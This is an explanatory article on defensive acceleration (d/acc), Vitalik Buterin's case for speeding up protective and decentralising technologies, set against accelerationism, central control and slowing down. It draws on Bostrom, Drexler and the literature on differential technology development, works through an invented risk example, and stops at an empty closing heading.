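# Defensive acceleration (d/acc): speeding up technologies that protect people and spread power

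## Where defensive acceleration came from and what it says

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a stance on technology that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, set out in November 2023. Its supporters want societies to keep inventing quickly but choose carefully what they invent. They favour technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, such as vaccines, indoor air cleaning and software that is hard to break into. They also want this protection to work without giving great power to a government, a company or an expert committee.

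### The argument of autumn 2023

Buterin joined a debate that had been running for six weeks. On 16 October, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) had published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a long statement in favour of technology and free markets. He wrote that he believed in "accelerationism", by which he meant deliberately speeding up technological development, and that more technology can solve any material problem. He listed "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the slogans of a campaign against technology, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder". The first name on his list of patron saints was @BasedBeffJezos, a leading voice of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technological progress should go as fast as possible without anyone steering it.

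Then, in mid-November, the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors gave few reasons, most of the staff threatened to quit, and Altman was back within days. Much of the public argument was about whether OpenAI was moving too fast towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

In *My techno-optimism*, published on 27 November, Buterin (2023) agreed with the accelerationists that delaying technology does harm. He pointed out that life expectancy rose so much over the past century that both world wars look like small dips on a chart of it. He disagreed with them about AI, which he thought might become a new kind of mind that overtakes ours, and about whether profit will select the right inventions. But the Altman affair had also made him wary of the usual remedy. OpenAI's board was supposed to be a safeguard,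 but in his view it had concentrated power in five unaccountable people who acted on secret information. He thought far too many plans to save the world had the same flaw of giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping they would use it well. This objection distinguishes d/acc from earlier safety proposals more than any fear of AI does.

Buterin compared the rival outlooks to views of a road. Opponents of technology see safety behind them and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. He sees danger behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. His view is only useful if people can choose a path, and most of his evidence that they can is environmental. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate research and subsidy. These are fair examples of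 people choosing a path, but governments acted on ozone only after the damage had begun, and a society might not get the chance to recover from an engineered plague.

### What the "d" stands for

In the 2023 essay the letter can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin suggests starting with defence.

**Defensive** refers to the offence–defence balance, which can be expressed as the cost of an attack divided by the cost of defending against it. A ratio above one favours the defender. If a burglar needs £1,000 of equipment to beat a £100 lock, the ratio is ten. Buterin uses "attack" broadly, for anything that goes against people's interests and that they feel they must react to, including spam, scams and missiles.

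**Differential** means that relative speed matters. The aim is to develop protective technology sooner relative to dangerous technology. If work on vaccines and work on engineered viruses both doubled in pace, the order in which they arrive would not change.

**Decentralised** concerns who runs the protection. The owner of an air filter can use it without anyone's permission. Spam filtering is also a real defence, but Buterin observes that the need for it has left email in the hands of a few large providers and made it very hard for anyone to run their own server. Spam filtering is therefore a much less clear example of d/acc when judged on decentralisation as well as defence.

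**Democratic** refers to how groups govern themselves, and Buterin ties it to defence in two ways. First, he partly credits Switzerland's mountains for its success in keeping power in its cantons and referendums despite pressure from larger neighbours. Second, he draws on his experience with Gitcoin Grants, which funds open-source projects by topping up small donations so that the number of donors counts for more than the amount they give. He proposed letting donors also pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups are far better at rewarding good things than at punishing bad ones, which is why even quite democratic organisations leave punishment to a central board. Good defences reduce the need for punishment. Faster vaccines, for instance, give a health authority less reason to punish people for spreading a disease.

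The Swiss example is suggestive at best, since plenty of mountainous places have had brutal rulers. Buterin gives a counterexample in his follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), where he says he wants defence like Switzerland's and "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". Castles are about as defensive as technology gets, but they helped local lords dominate the people around them. Strong defence can entrench a ruler as easily as it protects a free community, so decentralisation has to be a separate requirement.

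The follow-up also tightened the definition. In 2023 Buterin had joined the meanings with "or", but in 2025 he combined them as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", so a project now has to meet all of them. He had some reason to make the change, since he noted that some people were by then calling themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE".

### The map of defence

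Buterin divides defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, then splits each in two. He separates physical defences by scale, and digital ones by how hard it is to agree, in principle, on who the attacker is.

| Domain | What belongs there | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Large physical ("macro") | Infrastructure and conventional defence | Missile shields, satellite internet, tools for living without long supply chains |
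| Small physical ("micro") | Biology, and later nanotechnology | Air filtering, vaccines, early detection of epidemics |
| Cyber defence | Information, where people readily agree who the attacker is | Security chips in phones, hardened operating systems, cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing beyond the fact proved |
| Information defence | Information, where people often disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes (user-written corrections on X that need approval from across the political spectrum), prediction markets |

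He considers resilient infrastructure the most underrated defence in the large physical domain, ahead even of missile shields. Such infrastructure keeps working, or recovers quickly, when an attack gets through or an accident happens. He argues that broken supply chains, rather than the blast and initial radiation, would probably cause most deaths in a nuclear war, so equipment that lets people live semi-independently would save many lives. This equipment would also be of little use to an attacker.

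The two information domains differ in how much people agree about what counts as an attack. If a thief empties someone's digital wallet, nearly everybody agrees about who did wrong, and engineers can build protections without settling any political question. With a disputed news story, somebody has to judge what is true. Buterin accepts that this makes information defence "inherently more collective", which also makes it the domain where a central referee is hardest to avoid. Warnings about scams fall somewhere in between.

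Some of what Buterin wanted to include did not fit his map. Pol.is, a tool that helps divided communities find points of agreement, does not defend against an attacker, and he conceded that critics could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning". His 2025 essay dealt with this by adding another axis, running from "survive" to "thrive". Solar panels and batteries belong at both ends because they support economic growth and supply power when the grid fails. Superintelligence is a bigger gap, which Buterin discussed separately in 2023, saying that the four domains did not yet address it.

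### Earlier forms of the idea

Buterin told effective altruists, members of a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, that d/acc was a "re-branding" of their existing idea of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had named that idea two decades earlier. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) observed that even if a technology is banned, somebody will probably develop it if it has large commercial potential. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. So he proposed differential technological development, which means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biology he recommended vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, much like the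 technologies in Buterin's essay.

Bostrom and Buterin differ on politics. Buterin's approach is to build protection that does not depend on good people being in charge. Bostrom judged advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless they came from "countries we identify as responsible", in which case he welcomed them. Many dual-use technologies, which can both protect and harm, might fit this description. He also wanted vigorous work on surveillance, partly because it makes rules easier to enforce, and he kept pre-emptive force against other states as a last resort.

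Bostrom and Buterin also differ over AI. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, despite its dangers, because it could shorten the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and a working defence against it. Buterin regards superintelligence as the hardest problem his programme faces. Bostrom's definition also gives equal weight to slowing harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, whereas Buterin admitted in 2025 that his first essay had offered no specific strategy to "slow down the bad". The principle about sequence carried over, but much of the advice on whom to trust did not, so "re-branding" understates the change.

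An even older version appears in *Engines of Creation* by K. Eric Drexler (1986), the engineer who popularised nanotechnology. Drexler imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Against hostile ones he proposed "active shields", automated defences that would hunt dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt bacteria. He saw that the threat would come first by default, because a dangerous replicator would be far simpler to design than a system to stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system.

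Drexler's main answer was for a "leading force", the first government or group of governments to get assemblers, to use its lead to build the shields. He also wanted thumb-sized sealed laboratories in which hobbyists and engineers everywhere could safely test defences against threats, and he warned that policing strict enough to prevent independent development permanently would be about as dangerous as the development itself. His proposals already contained the tension between relying on a trusted leader and relying on a capable public, which Buterin would later try to resolve in the public's favour.

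Bostrom knew this work before he coined his own term. In August 1997, he asked on a mailing list whether anybody had studied the feasibility of active shields (Bostrom 1997, *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?*). He was replying to Anders Sandberg, who had said that in a world with nanotechnology he would invest in several shields and make each different from everybody else's. Sandberg's idea is closer in spirit to d/acc than anything in Bostrom's 2002 recommendations.

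### The name since 2023

Investors took up the idea within months. In May 2024 Matt Clifford, co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneurs First, announced a small London programme for founders under the name def/acc. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) described def/acc as building better defensive technology, which he thought was the best way to speed up progress "while taking risk seriously". He later said the programme was for founders whose companies would help a future with powerful AI go well. Other investors and policy people have since used the def/acc label. They share the defensive aim but usually say less about decentralisation, which makes sense for venture investors because they need companies that can charge for what they make.

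In November 2024 Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference, held a one-day summit on d/acc. The programme for Buterin's talk there, *The d/acc Vision* (2024), lists decentralised AI, neurotechnology and longevity alongside biological defence and physical resilience. In his January 2025 essay, he acknowledged that avoiding central points of control rules out many ordinary business models. Much of d/acc therefore depends on funding for public goods, which benefit many people whether or not they pay and which markets tend to underfund.

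In May 2026, OpenAI used the phrase in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, describing "defensive acceleration" as making sure that the most advanced AI gives a meaningful advantage to people building society's defences. Its method is trusted access, which means giving a powerful model first, or only, to vetted users, in this case biodefence developers and selected government bodies. R&D World reported that OpenAI had briefed the White House on the approach. The opposite approach is to release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

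OpenAI's version keeps the defensive and differential parts of Buterin's definition, since defenders get a capability before others do. It largely gives up the decentralised part, because one company decides who counts as a defender.

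## How it differs from faster technology, central control and slowing down

Buterin told supporters of e/acc that d/acc is a more selective subspecies of their view. The two camps agree on a good deal, above all that delaying technology kills people.

### The cost of delay

The argument starts from the fact that officials get more blame for approving a harmful treatment than for delaying a good one. When a new treatment harms somebody, the public can identify both the victim and the official who approved it, but people who die waiting for a good treatment that arrives three years late rarely know that it could have saved them. A cautious official will therefore ask for one more trial. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin calls the US Food and Drug Administration far too conservative, and he mocks a habit in bioethics of treating 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths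 from delay as a statistic. His examples are Covid tests, Covid vaccines and malaria vaccines.

The malaria case is more complicated than he suggests. European regulators gave the first malaria vaccine a favourable opinion in 2015, but the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended it for wide use only in 2021. Malaria was killing roughly 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. But the WHO had a reason to wait, because the main trial had recorded more meningitis among vaccinated children. It ran pilot programmes to check, and they found no such problem. The wait led to deaths that earlier use of the vaccine would have prevented, though nobody knew that in 2015. Cases like this support faster checking more strongly than they support skipping it.

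Vaccines are also defences, so slow approval holds back technology that d/acc wants to speed up. Supporters of d/acc and of Andreessen could therefore campaign for the same approval reforms. Buterin adds that slowing even one sector is risky, because sectors depend on each other, and that hostility to growth has a bad record. He blames the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s for helping to inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India.

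Rising life expectancy is evidence about the overall effect of past technology, but it doesn't show what to build next. Some inventions could have done great harm even as life expectancy rose, and we can infer little from the trend about an invention unlike any before it.

### Where the two views part

Andreessen and Buterin disagree mainly about profit: Andreessen trusts markets to find good uses for technology, while Buterin thinks they invest too much in some directions and too little in others. Buterin sees the past century as one of improvement, with climate change as the main exception, where the people who profit from burning fuel do not bear most of the damage. Andreessen replies that the average American emits less carbon than 100 years ago, even without much nuclear power, and that the Soviet Union's environmental record was far worse. But warming depends on total emissions, and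 America's total is well above its level of a century ago. The Soviet comparison is a fair point against state planning, though it doesn't show that markets correct such damage on their own.

Buterin grants that pessimists about earlier technologies, from the printing press to the aeroplane, have turned out wrong on balance, but he doubts that the same will hold for AI. If AI is a new kind of mind that may overtake ours, he thinks the better comparisons are humans surpassing other apes, or multicellular life surpassing single cells, where those surpassed fared less well. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10% on average. He admits that the case is speculative and depends on a long chain of steps. Andreessen treats AI as a "universal problem solver" and asserts that people will always be the masters of technology, but he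 gives no reason to expect this to hold for a technology that can outthink them. Their disagreement is therefore about which precedents apply to AI.

Andreessen and Buterin also disagree about weapons. Andreessen believes that a technologically strong America is a force for good and that weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. Buterin could see the appeal of this view in 2023, when American weapons were helping Ukraine defend itself. But he thinks that enthusiasm for weapons as a general rule requires betting that the strongest power will usually be on the right side, now and in the future. Automation makes a wrong bet more dangerous, because a ruler with an army of robots no longer needs soldiers who will obey. Andreessen still has a point, because declining to build a weapon does not stop a rival from building it. A country can respond by investing in missile shields, but shields alone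 may not deter an attacker.

### Removing one element at a time

In his 2025 follow-up, *d/acc*, Buterin tested his definition by dropping defence, decentralisation and acceleration in turn and asking what remained.

**Without defence**, d/acc becomes a decentralised e/acc, whose supporters want powerful tools in as many hands as possible. Buterin accepts that this might prevent one group from ruling everyone. But where attack is easier than defence, he expects either a catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and then stays in power permanently. He also thinks this approach doesn't address the problem of AI systems gaining power at the expense of people in general.

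Its supporters can answer that many competing groups would hold each other in check. For AI, this means encouraging many companies and communities to build their own systems so that none gets far ahead. Buterin knows from Ethereum how much work such a balance takes. One piece of software, Prysm, once ran more than 70% of the network's validators, the computers that agree on new blocks. Its share fell below 45% only after a deliberate campaign. A balance of power is also poor protection against weapons that a single user can set off. Suppose 1,000 groups could each make a dangerous virus, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance of at least one release that year would be about 63%, and it would rise if more groups had the tools.

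**Without decentralisation**, d/acc becomes safety through central control. The best argument for such control is that if one release is enough to cause a disaster, somebody may have to watch everyone. Buterin quotes an extreme scenario from Bostrom's later work in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to inspect. Buterin counts secrecy in biotechnology as a milder form of central control.

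He objects that central authorities are often the source of the danger, and cites three examples from Covid: government-funded research may have started the pandemic, the WHO took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and compulsory measures caused a political backlash that could last for decades. The first example is uncertain because nobody has established how the pandemic began. The second is stronger, because a mistaken central authority can mislead every country at once.

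Supporters of central control have good examples too. The WHO coordinated the campaign that eradicated smallpox, and the Montreal Protocol, one of Buterin's own examples, was a binding agreement between governments. If d/acc will not limit who has the tools, its defences must make each release much less harmful, and they must be in place before the tools spread.

Buterin has some evidence that people dislike central control, at least for AI. In November 2023 he ran nine small polls on social media. Each asked whether respondents would rather give a single company, government or multinational body a ten-year head start in advanced AI or delay it by ten years for everyone. Delay won every poll, seven of them by at least two to one, so his audience preferred giving up speed to giving up decentralisation. However, his followers are not a random sample of the public, and a poll cannot show which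 option is safer.

**Without acceleration**, d/acc would become an attempt to slow technology or shrink the economy. Buterin objects that delay is harmful. He also thinks slowing down is unstable unless a totalitarian state enforces it, since whoever finds a deniable way to cheat will pull ahead. He concedes that restraint can work for a while, as with the limited spread of nuclear weapons, but doesn't believe it can work forever.

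These objections are much stronger against permanent degrowth than against a short pause in one dangerous field, which would need to last only until a defence was ready. AI safety researchers told Buterin that general AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which would leave too little time to build everything he wanted. He called this the most compelling criticism of his first essay, and it led him to outline a way to restrict AI hardware in an emergency.

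Suppose a one-year pause would lose one year of technology's benefits, while a catastrophe would lose all of them for good. Someone who counts the next 50 years of benefits should accept the pause if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than about two percentage points, and for someone who counts the next 1,000 years, a cut of more than about a tenth of a point is enough. The lost benefits alone are therefore not a sufficient reason to reject a pause. People who oppose one on those grounds must also argue that it would fail to reduce the danger, or that governments would never lift it.

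### The e/acc reply

The best reply from e/acc accepts that defence matters but denies that anyone can reliably choose defensive technologies in advance. Andreessen takes this from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that useful knowledge is spread among the people close to each problem and that no planner can gather it. On this view, a committee that decides which inventions are protective will make mistakes that affect everyone. Andreessen says ordinary progress provides the solutions, such as the Green Revolution for hunger, heating for cold and vaccines for pandemics.

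The history of messenger-RNA vaccines partly supports this. For years, expert funders denied grants to Katalin Karikó for the research that made the Covid versions possible. But the US military's research agency chose well in 2013, when it backed Moderna's work on the technology, partly as a way to respond quickly to new diseases.

Hayek's point is also a stronger objection to a single planner than to d/acc as Buterin practises it. Buterin gives money to projects and tries to persuade others to do the same, and a bad grant wastes one funder's money. Andreessen also favours particular technologies. He praises Richard Nixon's call for 1,000 nuclear power plants by 2000, and he wants nuclear fusion too. He might say that he only wants governments to stop obstructing these industries, but he has still judged, from outside them, which technologies deserve support.

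Andreessen also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, and takes it to mean that markets are generous. It could equally mean that markets underpay for useful inventions, including protective ones, because investors care mostly about the 2%.

In the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) offer a more radical version based on physics rather than economics. They draw on "dissipative adaptation", a hypothesis that matter driven by a flow of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that capture more of that energy. In their account, life arose this way, and markets and machines continue the process. The essay *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* quotes their advice to have "faith" in the process and follow the "will of the universe". Jezos and bayeslord also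 see no need to worry about creating intelligent machines without consciousness, because they expect conscious machines to outcompete them.

This is a much weaker reply than Andreessen's. Even if the physical tendency is real, it doesn't follow that people should want what it leads to. Immune systems evolved because infections killed the animals whose defences were poor. If general progress produces protection in the same way, the people it should have protected may die before it arrives.

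### What evidence would decide between them

To judge between e/acc and d/acc, it would be useful to measure how long each dangerous capability existed before a working defence arrived, and to check whether that defence came from general progress or deliberate work. If defences usually arrived quickly as by-products of general progress, and the delays were shrinking as technology advanced, e/acc would have a strong case. Long delays that ended only after deliberate work on a defence would favour d/acc.

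The claim that nobody can pick winners can also be tested. Funders could publish lists of technologies they expect to protect people, and ten years later independent judges could compare those choices with a similar sum of ordinary venture investment. However, historians can study only the dangers that humanity survived, so a reassuring historical record would be weak evidence about dangers that leave no chance to recover.

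A case from December 2026 shows how mixed the evidence can be. The Block reported in *Vitalik Buterin says cryptography behind Ethereum's validators is 'no longer comfortably safe'* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their researchers used unreleased AI models to find weaknesses in some internet cryptography. The companies did not disclose details and said the public faced no immediate threat. Buterin inferred, partly from rumours among researchers, that the flaws affect elliptic curves, the mathematics that secures most cryptocurrency wallets.

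Cryptographers measure security in bits, and each lost bit halves the work of an attack. Most modern systems aim for 128 bits. BN254, an older system that some Ethereum privacy applications use, had only about 78, and Buterin guessed that it might now have 60. If he is right, the loss of 18 bits has made an attack about 260,000 times easier. The Ethereum Foundation told users of one such application, Tornado Cash, to withdraw their money. Buterin thinks a national government might now be able to break the stronger system that Ethereum's validators use, and he and other researchers are rushing to replace it.

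General progress in AI created this problem without anyone needing to build a weapon. It also revealed the problem to two companies, which gave a warning, and similar models may help engineers write the replacement. That much fits the e/acc account. But engineers have alternatives largely because cryptographers spent years preparing for quantum computers that could break elliptic curves, and so built a defence before the attack arrived. The speed of the switch will be better evidence than anything so far. Buterin complains that the companies have made the switch harder by keeping the target and severity of the attacks secret, so the people who need to upgrade must guess.

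### Buterin's 2026 restatement

Buterin had restated his position that February, when Anatoly Yakovenko, a co-founder of the rival blockchain Solana, suggested that he "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI with the full range of human mental abilities). In a post on X on 9 February, which RNWY quoted in *Vitalik Buterin Says the AI Agent Economy Needs Reputation Infrastructure* (2026), Buterin answered that the phrase was a mistake because it was "fundamentally undifferentiated". To him, it suggested doing something that somebody else would do two months later anyway, mainly to be the one at the top.

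The practical argument in that remark is that if a rival is two months behind, joining the leader brings AGI forward by two months at most, whereas a neglected defence might arrive years late without the right person working on it. The same reasoning counts against joining a crowded defensive field. It also rests on the assumption that it matters little who finishes first, which staff at a company that thinks itself more careful than its rivals would dispute.

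According to erdscribe's *Vitalik's Ethereum x AI Vision*, Buterin's post set two aims for AI. People should keep their freedom and power against threats from machines or other people, and the world should not "blow up", through either a hostile superintelligence or attacks that outpace defences. His proposed projects included AI models that run on a user's own computer and ways to pay for remote ones without revealing who is asking. Ten days later he criticised a developer's account of an autonomous AI agent. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* reported that he objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AI, which in practice means letting a system do more before anybody checks it.

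One of Buterin's February proposals partly supports the case for e/acc. Privacy campaigners have long told people to verify software instead of trusting its makers, but hardly anyone would read all that code. He now thinks a language model on the user's own machine could read it and check each transaction before the user signs. Much of the progress that made such models good enough came from the undirected AI race he declined to join.

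## How protective technologies can be made to arrive first

Some protective technologies are by-products of other work, such as language models that can check code. Differential technological development is an attempt to develop the rest before the dangers arrive. This only makes sense if people can change when a technology is invented, and if somebody will pay for the work.

### From bans to timing

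Bostrom came to the idea by considering the weakness of bans. In *Existential Risks* he compared chemicals that destroy ozone with machines that copy themselves in the wild. The ozone layer can still recover if a few factories ignore a ban on the chemicals, so imperfect enforcement may be enough. But a single escaped machine could be fatal, and hardly any ban can be enforced well enough to rule that out. For dangers of this kind, he wanted to speed up defences so that they were in place before an attack capability reached many independent powers, because a secret that many people share is extremely hard to contain. The most important deadline is therefore the spread of the capability, which may come some years after its invention.

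In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. He compares them to the locks on his house, which won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He also doubts that a technology's commercial potential is fixed. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, probably made some kinds of reactor so expensive to develop that nobody built them, even though no law banned them.

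Past bans suggest where this kind of delay is realistic. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg finds that bans tend to hold when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes the decision. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well because the materials and plants are hard to get. American export controls on strong encryption failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code. None of the bans he examined was completely effective. A ban on something people want usually only delays it, and the delay is most useful if somebody is building a defence in the meantime.

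Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into advice for governments, philanthropists and companies. A funder starts with one risk, looks at all the technologies that affect it, and identifies which would reduce the risk if they arrived sooner or later than planned. In a summary for other researchers, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they sort the helpful technologies by how they work. A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. A defensive technology reduces the risk without changing the dangerous technology. A substitute provides similar benefits with less risk. For a coal-fired power station, carbon capture is a safety technology, solar power is a substitute, and a sea wall would be a defensive technology because it protects against rising seas.

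These categories show whose cooperation a funder needs. A safety technology only works if the people who control the dangerous thing install it and use it properly. The United States began fitting code locks to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented them, that fitting lagged for years, and that officers may have set the codes to all zeros. A substitute only helps with people who want the benefit and not the harm, so someone who wants to start an epidemic will have no interest in a safer virus. A defence can work without the attacker's cooperation or even their knowledge, which is a good reason for Buterin to build his programme around defences.

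The strategy also requires foresight and some control over timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues find both "sometimes viable". Foresight is easiest when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists knew before anyone built a nuclear bomb that it would be far more powerful than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. But foresight can also fail badly, as it did in the 1960s when Soviet military censors saw no reason to suppress Pyotr Ufimtsev's research on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing a stealth bomber.

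Perhaps because of such cases, *Differential technology development* (2022) later made its proposal more modest. Its original abstract offered a "principle" for responsible innovation. By the end of 2023, the revised abstract described one lens among others, useful for generating options that still need fuller consideration.

### An invented example

A delay of a few years between an attack and its defence can matter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new attack capability will arrive in year 10 and a working defence in year 14, with a 2% chance of a disaster in each year between. The chance of at least one disaster over n unprotected years is 1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ, which is about 7.8% for four years.

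| What happens | Attack arrives | Defence arrives | Unprotected years | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 7.8% |
| Funding speeds up the defence | Year 10 | Year 11 | 1 | 2.0% |
| The same funding also helps attackers | Year 8 | Year 11 | 3 | 5.9% |
| A partial ban delays the attack | Year 12 | Year 14 | 2 | 4.0% |
| All research goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 | 4.0% |

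Funding the defence removes about three-quarters of the risk. But much defensive research also reveals something about how to attack. If the project brings the attack forward by two years, the risk falls by only about a third as much as the funder hoped. If it brings the attack forward by three years, the unprotected period is back to four years and the funding has not reduced the risk. Funders therefore need to estimate how many years a project brings each side forward, which is harder than deciding that it is "for defence".

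The last row is awkward for d/acc because it supports speeding up everything. Doubling the pace of all research keeps the order the same but halves the unprotected period. Bostrom used similar reasoning when he favoured developing superintelligence early. Nielsen replies that the benefit is not at all obvious, since a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. If faster research brought the attack forward to year 3 but the defence only to year 8, the risk would rise to 9.6%.

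Another problem is that faster research shortens only part of the wait. Suppose manufacturing and installing the defence takes two of the original four years and can't be hurried. Doubling the speed of research would then leave a three-year gap and a 5.9% risk. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about AI systems that carry out AI research, because the human institutions that must respond to new capabilities may not speed up with them. They also expect progress to be uneven. If forecasting attacks is easier to automate than building weapons, defenders would gain. But safety research may lag behind other AI research because its success is harder to measure. They suggest that companies compare how far they have automated the two kinds of research.

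The example also assumes that the defence works perfectly. If it prevented only three-quarters of disasters, a 0.5% yearly risk would remain. Over the next 20 years that adds up to about 9.5%, more than the risk during the original four-year gap. A mediocre defence is still much better than none, but a funder who looked only at arrival dates would overrate it.

The yearly risk is unlikely to stay constant either. It will probably be low while only a couple of laboratories have the capability, then rise as others copy it. A restriction that limits the capability to a few careful laboratories for two years could therefore be worth nearly as much as a defence that arrives two years sooner.

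### Solar power, ozone and encryption

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin uses solar power as his main evidence that people can change when technologies arrive. Its price history shows how decades of research funding and subsidies could have sped it up. Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11% of the original.

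On this account, the price of panels depends more on how many manufacturers have made than on the date, so governments that paid for panels before they were competitive made prices fall sooner. If subsidies make total shipments double every two years instead of every three, ten doublings take 20 years instead of 30. This account probably overstates the effect of subsidies, because some of the improvement came from advances elsewhere that would have happened anyway. But the overstatement would have to be very large for subsidies to have made no difference.

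Law can speed up the development of safer substitutes, as it did for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once used in fridges and spray cans. In the 1970s, chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, looked for alternatives but largely stopped around 1980, when strict regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986, the year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The chemistry had not become much easier, but with an international agreement closer, DuPont expected to have customers for the alternatives soon.

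Solar power and CFC substitutes both arrived long after the technologies they replaced, so they show that people can speed up a protective technology but not that they can get it in place first. They also illustrate Sandbrink and colleagues' argument that the strategy can still help when a harmful technology has already spread.

Sandberg gives a better example of protection that came first. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could break the encryption in common use. The American standards agency NIST published the first set of replacements in 2024, before anybody was known to have built a large enough machine. This is differential technological development almost exactly as Bostrom described it. It was an unusually easy case because the warning was a mathematical proof, it came decades in advance, and almost everyone with a secret wanted the defence.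 Even so, much of the world's software still uses the old encryption.

### The argument that the order is already fixed

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever they choose now. Each invention depends on earlier ones, as telescopes depended on ground lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, they say, somebody soon takes the next step because it is profitable or gives a military advantage.

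Much of their evidence consists of simultaneous discoveries. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. A recent example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, only about two years after enough computing power became available.

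Barnett and colleagues attribute some countries' turn away from nuclear power to the availability of coal, gas and other substitutes. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Barnett and colleagues treat human cloning as a real exception, though they think one generation is too short a test.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, wrote *Technocalvinism* as a reply for the Cosmos Institute. He points to inventions that people could have used much earlier than they did. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but not on carts. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a geared computer for tracking the heavens, and nobody made machines of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Sandberg calls such cases "sleeping beauties" and adds the semaphore line, a chain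 of signalling towers that people could have built much earlier.

Drago also complains that the Mechanize argument can't be proved wrong. If a society leaves a technology unused for centuries, a determinist can always say that the technology was not important enough to count. This is a reasonable complaint about the general claim, but a more specific version could be tested. Barnett and colleagues could name a technology now and predict that it will arrive within a certain time of becoming possible.

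Simultaneous discovery shows that individual inventors are replaceable, since Héroult would have found the process without Hall, but it doesn't show that the conditions they shared were inevitable on that date. Both men needed cheap, plentiful electricity, which was available because other people had spent years developing generators. Somebody who wants a defence sooner can pay for its prerequisites. Simultaneous discovery is also weak evidence about the order in which two different things will arrive, such as a virus and its vaccine, that depend on separate lines of research.

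The bigger weakness is timescale. Barnett and colleagues accept that bans and other steering can cause delay, but reply that delay only postpones the inevitable. For differential technological development, postponement may be enough. In the invented example, every technology eventually arrives and the attack still comes before the defence, so the whole gain comes from moving one date by three years. A claim that technologies arrive in "roughly" the same order is compatible with a shift of that size, and so is a two-year wait between having the computers for GPT-4 and training it.

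Governments have arranged delays of this length before. Nielsen's example is ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. Since 2018, the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML is far ahead and surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks copying it might take well over a decade. But he has heard several explanations for the monopoly, so we can't count on finding a similar bottleneck for the next dangerous technology.

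The determinists' argument still helps funders decide where to spend money. If a defence is already profitable and several companies are working on it, another grant may bring it forward by only a few weeks. Sandberg thinks money speeds up a technology most in understudied fields, especially when the defence is simple, unglamorous and builds on a technology that already works. He warns against using the atomic bomb and the Moon landing as models, even though he thinks each programme brought its technology forward by at least a decade. Each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget in the middle of an arms race. Drago uses the Moon landing as a model anyway, and is right that it proves a technology can be made to arrive sooner, but solar panels are a more useful example for a funder with $10 million.

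### Who pays for protection

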